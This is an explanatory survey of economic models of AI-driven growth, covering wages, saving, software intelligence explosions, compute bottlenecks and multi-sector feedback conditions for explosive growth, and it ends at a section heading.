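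The capital loop adds little to such a gain as long as machines need workers. With capital earning a third of income, a productivity gain of 0.55% raises output by about 0.8% once firms have bought the extra machines that the gain makes worthwhile. With a capital exponent of 0.95, the same gain would eventually raise output by nearly 12%. But most of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and the models of explosive growth comes from how many tasks they assume AI can do. Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on a limited set of tasks over ten years, while the other models show what would happen if AI could do nearly all tasks and do not predict when that will be.

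Recent US data may already look better than Acemoglu's forecast. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He inferred this from healthy output growth and a revision to official statistics that cut the number of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000. If AI caused the whole difference, it contributed more in one year than Acemoglu expects in ten. But this estimate is of output per worker, which, unlike total factor productivity, also rises when firms buy more equipment. We also can't tell from one good year whether growth has changed lastingly or a one-time gain is arriving over several years.

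### Wages and labour's share of income

When machines can replace workers, labour's share of income falls in almost all of these models. Wages can still rise if output grows fast enough to offset the falling share.

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls, as Solow's function Y = (0.5·√K + √L)² shows. Its elasticity of substitution is 2, so machines replace workers easily but not perfectly. As capital per worker rises from 4 to 10,000, labour's share falls from 50% to 2%, but output per worker grows so much that the wage rises about 25-fold. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, although those in some occupations may lose.

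Wages can also fall when capital shifts from workers' equipment to robots. In another of Trammell and Korinek's examples, one sector uses only robots and another uses people with equipment. When robots become more productive, investors move capital out of the second sector, which makes its workers less productive. If equipment earns one third of that sector's income, a fourfold improvement in robots halves the wage. To prevent wages from falling, the technology that people work with would have to improve at least half as fast as the robots.

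Land worsens the outlook for wages because, as robots multiply, each robot and each worker has less land to work with. With a land share of 5% and progress that improves only machines, wages rise in the long run only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 20. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages fall towards zero.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines the path to full automation by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task a human can. In its model, output requires many tasks, and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Machines can do the simpler tasks and, over time, more complex ones.

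| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do all tasks after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do all tasks after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

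Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual and by 18% once automation is complete. The model holds all other technology fixed, so all of this growth comes from automation and the machines people buy as a result.

Wages collapse before machines can do every task. While the tasks that only people can do keep every worker busy, labour is scarce and well paid. As machines take over more tasks, fewer remain for people, and the existing machines are spread across more tasks. Eventually some workers move to tasks that machines could also do, where they can earn no more than a machine. With Korinek and Suh's initial capital stock, this happens when machines can do about 82% of tasks. Building more machines postpones that point, which is why the authors call the process a race between automation and capital accumulation.

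After the collapse, workers in the simulations earn about 36% of their initial wage. Trammell and Korinek, one of whom also co-wrote the scenarios, caution that current data are not enough to determine this number. Other versions of the production function fit today's economy equally well but give a different wage after full automation. The model is better evidence that wages could rise and then fall than of how far they would fall.

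Korinek and Suh also show that a fixed factor, such as minerals or land, can reverse their most hopeful result. If that factor has a 10% share of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. Its scarcity slows the building of machines, which can no longer keep up with automation after about 25 years. The economy then stagnates, and workers earn only what a machine earns.

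A government could protect wages by slowing automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would have to start slowing automation in year 14, and wages would then grow exponentially. At first this reduces output only slightly, but eventually output is a tiny fraction of what full automation could have produced.

People may also keep some jobs because customers prefer human workers. In Hanson's model, growth remains fast even if services that only people can provide keep an exponent of 0.05. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with it. Without such services, wages eventually fall as fast as computer prices. Trammell and Korinek observe that people still spend large sums on horses and sailboats long after engines replaced them for most purposes. They mention childcare, sport and religious services as work that might stay human, but add that economic theory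 cannot predict what such services will be worth. Wages along the way would also depend on how quickly machines learn physical work.

Hanson notes that people's incomes could rise rapidly despite lower wages if they kept a constant fraction of all capital, although someone who lives only on wages would not benefit.

### Why people would keep saving

The capital loop stops if people stop investing, and rapid growth gives them a reason to invest less. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a few years might prefer to spend more now. But in an automated economy, saving also earns a much higher return than it does today.

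Economists describe this choice with a rule for how fast people let their consumption grow:

growth of consumption = (A − δ − ρ)/ζ

A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. As in the condition for finite welfare, ρ is the discount rate and ζ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. A higher ζ makes people more reluctant to give up consumption now to be richer later.

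Korinek and Suh derive the long-run saving rate that this rule implies when machines can do all the work. They use ρ = 4%, δ = 10%, ζ = 2 and A = 0.5. The table also includes cases with a higher ζ and more productive machines.

| A | Saving rate, ζ = 2 | Growth, ζ = 2 | Saving rate, ζ = 4 | Growth, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 18% | 38% | 9% |
| 1 | 53% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| 2 | 52% | 93% | 28% | 47% |

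People save a smaller share as machines become more productive, but that share never falls below 1/ζ, which is 50% or 25% here. Growth rises because the return on each machine increases far more than the saving rate falls. In Korinek and Suh's initial economy, capital growth of 2% a year takes about 26% of output, so saving there would more than double.

Trammell and Korinek give a more general argument for the case in which A keeps improving. As long as ζ stays below some fixed level, people choose ever-faster growth in consumption, so saving does not fall enough to stop the acceleration. This may not hold if ζ rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people get richer. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay suggests something similar, arguing that human senses can take in only so much and that further consumption eventually adds little to life. If so, people might lose interest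 in saving before any shortage of land or energy stopped growth. Nobody has observed people at such incomes, so modelers can only assume how ζ would change.

Saving also depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on income from capital save more than people who live mainly on wages, so a shift of income towards capital would raise saving. In other models, retirees own most of the capital and want to spend their wealth soon, so the same shift lowers saving.

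Because saving is a choice, expectations of rapid growth should raise interest rates before the growth arrives. People who expect to be much richer will lend only at a high rate. With Korinek and Suh's values for ρ and ζ, consumption growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 8%, and growth of 18% implies 40%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates should also be high if people expect advanced AI to threaten their lives, because people have less reason to save money they may not live to spend.

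*Strategic Wealth Accumulation* is the title of a paper that finds a further effect.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households will receive AI labour in proportion to the capital they own when it arrives. Each household saves more to get a larger share. Because they all do so, nobody's share changes, but the extra capital lowers the return on capital. Bonds bring no claim on AI labour, so they must pay more than capital does to attract buyers. Interest rates can therefore be high years before the technology exists, even as households save heavily and the return on capital falls.

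Chow and colleagues used interest rates to test what investors believe. When they wrote, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

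## Automated research: when AI improves AI

The capital loop depends on factories, chips and robots, which take time and money to build. Research on AI software can form a loop without more of them. Better software lets the same data centre run more AI researchers, and the larger group can look for the next improvement. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

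### The research equation

The semi-endogenous growth model that Jones proposed in 1995 describes research with one equation:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is its improvement per year. In AI research, A can stand for software efficiency, meaning how much work a given amount of computing power can do. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

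The duplication parameter, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52%. The fishing-out parameter, β, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5, each time technology doubles, the percentage improvement that the same researchers achieve in a year falls by 29%. Restoring the old pace would take 1.78 times as many researchers.

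When people do the research, better technology does not increase the number of researchers. Suppose β is 0.5 and a fixed staff initially improves technology by 10% a year. After 20 years, technology is four times as good, but it improves by only 5% a year. After 60 years, it is 16 times as good and improves by 2.5% a year. If the number of researchers instead grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows r times as fast as that number, where r = λ/β.

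### When AI does the research

Suppose AI takes over all the research. The amount of research labour is then the machine intelligence available, which is computing power, C, multiplied by software efficiency:

L = C·A

To see what software can do alone, hold C fixed. Substituting C·A for L in the research equation gives

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the feedback equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if p is above 1, meaning λ is greater than β, or equivalently r is above 1.

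Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas keep getting harder to find. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace by 1.78, but it also doubles the number available, so progress accelerates. With β = 0.7, the number needed grows by a factor of 2.24, which is more than the doubling supplies, so progress slows.

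Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is about 7% less time when β is 0.5 and about 7% more when β is 0.7. The table shows software efficiency as a multiple of its initial level if the first doubling takes a year.

| Year | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.7 (r = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 32 | 21 |
| 10 | 65,000 | 1,024 | 224 |
| 14 | 1 trillion | 16,384 | 1,050 |
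| 15 | Infinite | 32,768 | 1,500 |

With β = 0.5, the equation reaches a singularity after about 15 years. With β = 0.7, progress slows but never stops, and software still improves 1,500-fold over the same period.

### Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They define a software intelligence explosion as AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software, without additional hardware. They assume that AI can do every task in AI research.

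An example with AI systems that write research papers illustrates the threshold. At first, one system writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems.

| Papers needed for each successive doubling | Months that each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Progress is exponential |
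| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Infinite efficiency after 8 months |

In every row, each doubling takes more papers than the last. Progress accelerates only in the third row, where the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the number of systems writing them.

The loop could start with a very large workforce, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computers used to train a model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. Software efficiency was then doubling about every six months, and they guessed that automated researchers might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

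The pace of later doublings depends on r. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before, and the doubling time falls below a week within four doublings.

These figures ignore duplicated effort, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. With λ = 0.6 and the same values of r, each doubling would take 20% longer or 24% less time than the one before, depending on r. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how sharply.

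Eth and Davidson estimate from past progress in software that r is roughly 1 to 4. They lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because that progress came while computing power was growing quickly. More computing power let researchers run more experiments, and each increase in model scale may have made new easy improvements available. Both advantages would disappear if hardware were fixed. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would keep progress accelerating, leaving aside regulation and other human limits.

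Acceleration could still be too brief to matter much. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore simulate how large it would be. The main inputs are the initial speed-up from automated researchers, the value of r, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

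Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means AI's recent yearly gain from better software and more computing power combined. The 60% estimate can be higher than Forethought's 50% estimate for acceleration because a large initial jump can compress several years of progress into one even if progress then slows.

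Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers. In an online discussion of their paper, one of them agreed that the distance to the limits of software is much more uncertain than the simulations allow. A wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

### Running AI more cheaply and making it more capable

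In the equation L = C·A, quantity can substitute for quality, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli keeps Jones's research equation but divides research into many tasks, and doing plenty of one task cannot make up for doing too little of another. Better AI can then help research through greater efficiency or greater capability. Efficiency is the amount of useful work a unit of computing power does on tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. An AI that starts writing better code with the same computing power has become more efficient, because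 it could already write code. It becomes more capable only when it can perform a task that previously required a person.

Efficiency alone cannot sustain an explosion because the tasks still done by humans limit research output. This limit keeps rising only if AI keeps taking over more tasks. Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, unlimited computing power raises research output to only about six times what the human staff would produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

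Teaching AI to do more research tasks is not enough to cause runaway growth. Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to do the work of 1,000 more. If efficiency does not improve, its research output can at most double, however many tasks AI learns to do, because each new task spreads the same computing power more thinly.

Suppose that a 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Tadepalli defines two returns:

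efficiency returns = λ·η/β

capability returns = λ·μ/((1−σ)·β)

An explosion requires both quantities to be above 1, and the lower one determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run. If AI could do every task and η were 1, the capability condition would no longer apply, and an explosion would require only that λ/β be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to research on AI efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The result is 1.07, which means each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Just over 2 times would be enough for runaway growth.

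Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli relies on the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023, the time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

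Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations when the inputs vary over ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion.

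The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency has the lower returns of the two in 80% of the simulations. An error in the estimated growth of research staff would not change which is lower, because both calculations divide by that number.

But the capability estimate depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours for which METR had measured human completion times. Capability returns would be about 1.4 with either assumption alone: the lowest of Tadepalli's estimates for how task lengths are distributed, or tasks that cannot replace one another at all. With both assumptions, returns would fall to about 0.5, and capability would be the obstacle.

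The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Published estimates of this rate differ more than tenfold. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth where it grows fastest. Knowing the rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

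The model could underestimate the chance of an explosion because it assumes that people always keep some research tasks, so it cannot describe full automation. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task. On the other hand, it leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both returns are above 1.

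### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test many of their ideas about AI by training models, which takes computing power as well as labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of the two. They hold computing power fixed while better software multiplies the number of AI systems doing research. Whether progress accelerates then depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power.

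| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)·λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

Here γ is the exponent on computing power in research effort. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, progress accelerates if the elasticity is above 1. If it is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if γ is below one sixth. If it is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, like the extra ovens in the bakery with one baker, and progress could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

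They estimated the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If one is easy to substitute for the other, the companies should have used much more computing power per employee as a result. The companies did, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

A second version of the model counts experiments instead of units of computing power, and assumes that a useful experiment must be close in scale to the company's largest models. Because those models grew quickly, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra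 experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed that it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is one of its main inputs. The estimate of 2.58 also falls to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently.

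The two versions differ on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they need not, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If that compute fell as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the supply of experiments and researchers would grow together, and the condition would again be λ > β, whatever the elasticity. If experiments must keep up with the largest models, better software does not have this effect, because it makes large training runs and experiments more productive by the same factor.

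Eth and Davidson are fairly optimistic that researchers could work around a shortage. They note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before running an experiment, choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear. However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to learn from small experiments does not change the conditions in the table. It speeds up research at every stage but does not remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from ever smaller ones.

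*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other resources besides experiments that could run short: human labour for the parts of research that AI cannot do, and computing power for running AI researchers and training new models. A shortage of any of these could weaken the loop.

### Thorstad's objection and the reply

Some critics see diminishing returns as a reason to doubt runaway progress, whatever the details of AI research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) criticizes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

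Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove this difficulty, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". Even a small decline in research productivity would grow very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

In the research equation, this means that β stays above 0 when AI does the research. The models of software explosions already assume that, and progress in them can still accelerate if β is below λ. Thorstad acknowledges that Davidson and Roodman include diminishing research productivity in their models, but considers it a reason for doubt, along with bottlenecks and physical limits.

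The size of the decline matters because returns to research, r, can be far above 1 even while research productivity falls steeply. In one of Thorstad's own examples, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so maintaining the pace of progress took 18 times as much research. But if the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled more than 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. This implies an r of about 5.

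Another objection is that copies of an AI may be worth less than additional human researchers. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson and a co-author defend the singularity hypothesis against Thorstad and other critics. A reader of the draft objected that identical copies would share blind spots, whereas people bring different training and ideas. Davidson's co-author replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and work on different problems. A company that hires more people, by contrast, eventually has to settle for less talented ones.

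Small losses from copying could matter when r is close to 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency must multiply effective research labour by at least 1.78 to keep progress from slowing. If shared blind spots among the copies reduced the gain to a factor of 1.7, progress would slow.

Thorstad's demand for evidence that rapid growth would last is harder to answer. The equation assumes that λ and β stay constant while software improves by many orders of magnitude, and historical data cannot show that they would. If β were 0.5 for the first ten doublings and then rose to 0.7, acceleration would end after about seven and a half years. By then, software would be about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start, and its efficiency would still be doubling roughly every six months.

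## Several sectors that speed one another up

If the difficulty of improving software rises too quickly, the software loop slows down. But AI could also design better chips, work in factories and do research in other fields. Progress in each of these areas would eventually supply more machine intelligence to the others, so the loops can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone.

### Two technologies that help each other

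Suppose one fixed team works on software and another on chips. Both technologies have a β of 0.5 and initially improve by 10% a year. If neither affects the other, progress in both keeps slowing.

Now suppose that better chips speed up software research, because the team can run more experiments, and that better software speeds up chip design. If S is software efficiency, H is chip quality and u is the strength of the spillover in each direction, the growth rates are

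growth of S = 10% · H^u / S^0.5

growth of H = 10% · S^u / H^0.5

The table shows the level of each technology as a multiple of where it started.

| Spillover u | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 90 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 30 | Growth keeps slowing |
| 0.4 | 6 | 58 | 613 | Growth keeps slowing |
| 0.6 | 9 | 1,024 | 10 billion | Infinite in year 100 |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three rows. With u = 0.6, each doubling of software efficiency lets chip quality double 1.2 times before chip research falls back to its old pace. Each doubling of chip quality does the same for software, so one doubling of software efficiency leads to 1.44 further doublings. With u = 0.4, it leads to only 0.64 of a doubling.

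Growth is explosive (super-exponential) if the product of the two spillovers is greater than the product of the two fishing-out parameters. With u = 0.6, the first product is 0.36 and the second is 0.25, so growth is explosive. A strong spillover can make up for a weak one. For example, spillovers of 0.9 in one direction and 0.3 in the other give 0.27, which is still above 0.25. But if chips help software and software does nothing for chips, the product of the spillovers is zero and there is no feedback loop.

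A one-way spillover can still spread explosive growth from one sector to another. Aghion and colleagues describe an AI that improves its own cognitive abilities at an accelerating rate and also speeds up research on physical work. Productivity in physical work then explodes too, unless natural laws cap it.

Davidson and colleagues arrange these effects in a matrix, which can cover any number of sectors. Each entry is the percentage by which a 1% increase in one stock, such as software or chips, speeds up additions to another. Growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the entries together amplify a change, and it is 1.1 in the example with u = 0.6.

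### Capital and research

Capital can take the place of one of the two technologies. Aghion and colleagues study an economy in which better technology raises output, output buys machines, and machines do part of the research:

Y = A^θ·K^α·L^(1−α)

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

dA/dt = c·K^κ·A^(1−β)

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1%, and κ is the percentage by which research speeds up when there is 1% more capital. The saving rate s, the rate of wear and tear δ, the workforce L and the human research staff (which is part of the constant c) all stay fixed. Aghion and colleagues interpret α and κ as the shares of tasks that machines perform in production and in research. A singularity occurs if

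θ/(1−α) × κ/β > 1

When technology improves by 1%, the capital loop eventually raises the capital stock by θ/(1−α)%. Each 1% of extra capital eventually improves technology by κ/β%. The product of the two is the loop gain, the further percentage improvement in technology that each 1% improvement produces in one pass around the loop.

If θ is 1 and α, κ and β are all one half, the loop gain is 2, so the economy reaches a singularity. This happens even though people still do half the work in both production and research, capital has diminishing returns in both sectors, and ideas get harder to find. But the result depends on the Cobb–Douglas form, which rules out bottlenecks.

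The condition also covers complete automation. As α approaches 1, the first factor grows without limit, so the loop gain exceeds 1 no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. Philip Trammell made this point in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a pair of signed reviews of the paper, and thought it could have been the headline result. He also considered an economy that fully automates production while a fixed number of people do all the research. Technology then improves ever more slowly but never stops, and the growth rate of output rises without limit, while output stays finite at every date (a Type I explosion).

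### A wrong proof of a correct condition

Aghion and colleagues tried to prove the condition by showing that the growth rate of technology rises at least as fast as some positive power of technology, which would imply a singularity. Trammell noticed that the last step of the published proof was wrong and supplied a correct proof of the same condition.

Charles Jones, one of the paper's three authors, suspected that there was a simpler proof and used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025, he gave it to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, which found one. The prompt already included the definition of the loop gain and the condition for a singularity, a loop gain above 1, so the model contributed only the proof. Jones published the result in January 2026 in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* and commented, "I wish I'd come up with this myself back in 2017!"

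The proof replaces capital and technology with two new variables, k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β.

1. Leaving out wear and tear, the equations become dk/dt = c₁·a^n and da/dt = c₂·k^m, where n = θ/β and m = κ/(1−α). The growth of each variable now depends only on the other one, and n·m is the loop gain.
2. Combining the two equations shows that, once a is large enough, da/dt is at least C·a^η, where C is a constant and η = m(n+1)/(m+1).
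3. This is the feedback equation with p = η, so a becomes infinite at a finite date if η is above 1. That is true exactly when n·m is above 1.

In the example with a loop gain of 2, n is 2 and m is 1, so η is 1.5. Wear and tear can delay the singularity but not prevent it, because losses grow in proportion to k, while gains eventually grow faster.

### Why automating all research may not be enough

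A β of 0.5 is optimistic for the economy as a whole. Davidson and colleagues use a value of 3.1, so each doubling of technology makes the next 1% improvement more than eight times as hard. They also assume that labour earns 60% of income, which makes α 0.4.

Suppose that machines take over all research but no further tasks in production. With θ and κ equal to 1, the loop gain is

1/0.6 × 1/3.1 = 0.54

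A 1% improvement in technology leads to another 0.54%, then 0.29%, and so on, for a total gain of about 2.2%. Automation therefore makes outside progress more valuable but cannot keep growth going without it.

Automating production strengthens the loop. If machines take over a share f_Y of the production tasks that people do now, the exponent on human labour falls from 0.6 to 0.6·(1−f_Y). With research fully automated, the loop gain reaches 1, the threshold for explosive growth, when this exponent falls to 1/3.1, at f_Y ≈ 46%.

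### Adding software and chips

That calculation treats all research as one sector with steeply diminishing returns. But research has been much more productive in chips and software than in the rest of the economy, and both directly increase the supply of machine intelligence. In their 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson and colleagues therefore separate them from other research. The amount of AI labour in their model depends on the number of chips, the quality of each chip and the efficiency of the software. Growth is explosive if

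f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

Each f is an automation share, the fraction of tasks in a sector that machines perform. Y stands for the production of goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware research and A for research on all other technology. Each r measures the returns to research in a sector. The values of r come from historical data on research effort and progress, and are about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for all other technology.

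Each term measures how much extra machine intelligence comes back through one route when machine intelligence rises by 1%.

| Term | How the loop works | Contribution if machines do all the work |
|---|---|---|
| f_Y | AI workers raise output, which buys more chips | 1 |
| f_S·r_S | AI researchers improve software, so the same chips do more work | About 1 |
| f_H·r_H | AI researchers improve chips, so each one does more work | 5 |
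| f_A·r_A/(1−α) | AI researchers improve other technology, which raises output and buys more chips | 0.54 |

The last term is divided by 1−α because the capital loop multiplies the gain in output by 1/(1−α). The production term has no such factor because AI workers replace only labour, whose exponent of 1−α cancels the capital loop's multiplier.

If machines perform the same share of tasks in every sector, the four contributions add up to about 7.5 times that share, so growth is explosive once the share passes about 13%. The threshold is higher if automation is limited to certain sectors.

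| Where machines take over tasks | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | About 100% |

Land and other fixed factors make little difference. If a fixed factor accounts for 10% of production, the threshold for equal automation rises only from 13% to 14%. The effect is small because a fixed factor weakens only the two loops that run through output, which supply about a fifth of the total feedback.

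The returns to hardware research matter much more, since they supply two thirds of it. If r_H were 2 instead of 5, machines would have to perform about 22% of tasks in every sector. The low threshold therefore depends mainly on hardware research remaining as productive as it has been.

Growth would speed up well before the threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the model for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The effect gets stronger as automation spreads because each new feedback loop also amplifies the gains from the others.

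### How soon growth would become infinite

The condition shows whether growth is explosive, but not how quickly it takes off. Davidson and colleagues therefore ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. The sum in the table is the left-hand side of their condition.

| Automation | Sum | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of tasks elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 years |
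| 20% of tasks in every sector | 1.51 | About 9 years |
| 15% of tasks in every sector | 1.13 | About 16 years |

Fully automated software research leads to a singularity sooner than 20% automation everywhere, although its sum is lower. This is probably because software already improves much faster than most other technology. In the feedback equation, too, the date of the singularity depends on both the initial pace of growth and the exponent.

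The six-year result also shows that a small amount of automation in other sectors can determine whether growth is explosive. With r_S at 1, software research alone is at the threshold, and 5% automation in the other sectors adds 0.33, so growth stays explosive as long as r_S is above about 0.67. If r_S were only 0.5, the low end of Eth and Davidson's range, growth would be explosive with 8% automation in the other sectors but not with 5%.

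These dates count from the moment machines take over the tasks. The model does not predict when that will happen, so the dates are not forecasts of when growth will take off. If the sum is only slightly above 1, output may take many decades to become infinite.

### Reasons to doubt the short dates

Davidson and colleagues call the investment rates in their simulation unrealistic. If a singularity is driven partly by growth in the number of chips, the economy must eventually double its stock of chips in a month, then a week, then a day. Building factories and power plants takes longer than that. Such delays would have the largest effect on the last years before the singularity, stretching them out, so the simulation is more useful for comparing patterns of automation than for predicting dates.

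The Cobb–Douglas form is another important simplification, because it keeps the machine-performed tasks' share of total income fixed however plentiful AI labour becomes. With equal automation at the 13% threshold, that share is about 8%. If other tasks became bottlenecks, the share would shrink and the loops would weaken. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still be explosive in that case if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. They describe their overall result as "a statement about possibility".

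People also have to keep investing. The saving rate does not appear in Aghion and colleagues' condition, so an economy that saves 10% of its output reaches a singularity later than one that saves 30%, but still reaches it. This assumes that the rate stays constant, and Seth Benzell, who reviewed the paper alongside Trammell, objected to that assumption. In Benzell's models, automation moves income from young savers to retired spenders, and saving can fall so much that later generations have less output than they would have had without automation.

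Firms might also lose the incentive to do research. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues consider innovations that require one step done by machines and another done by people. Faster machines shorten the time before a competitor's innovation replaces the last one, which reduces the reward for the human step. If each innovation were replaced immediately, that reward would fall to zero and growth would taper off. The four-sector condition does not include this effect. The effect matters most for research that firms fund in the hope of temporary profits, and would matter less if governments paid for the work.

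### Training, data and the strength of the loops today

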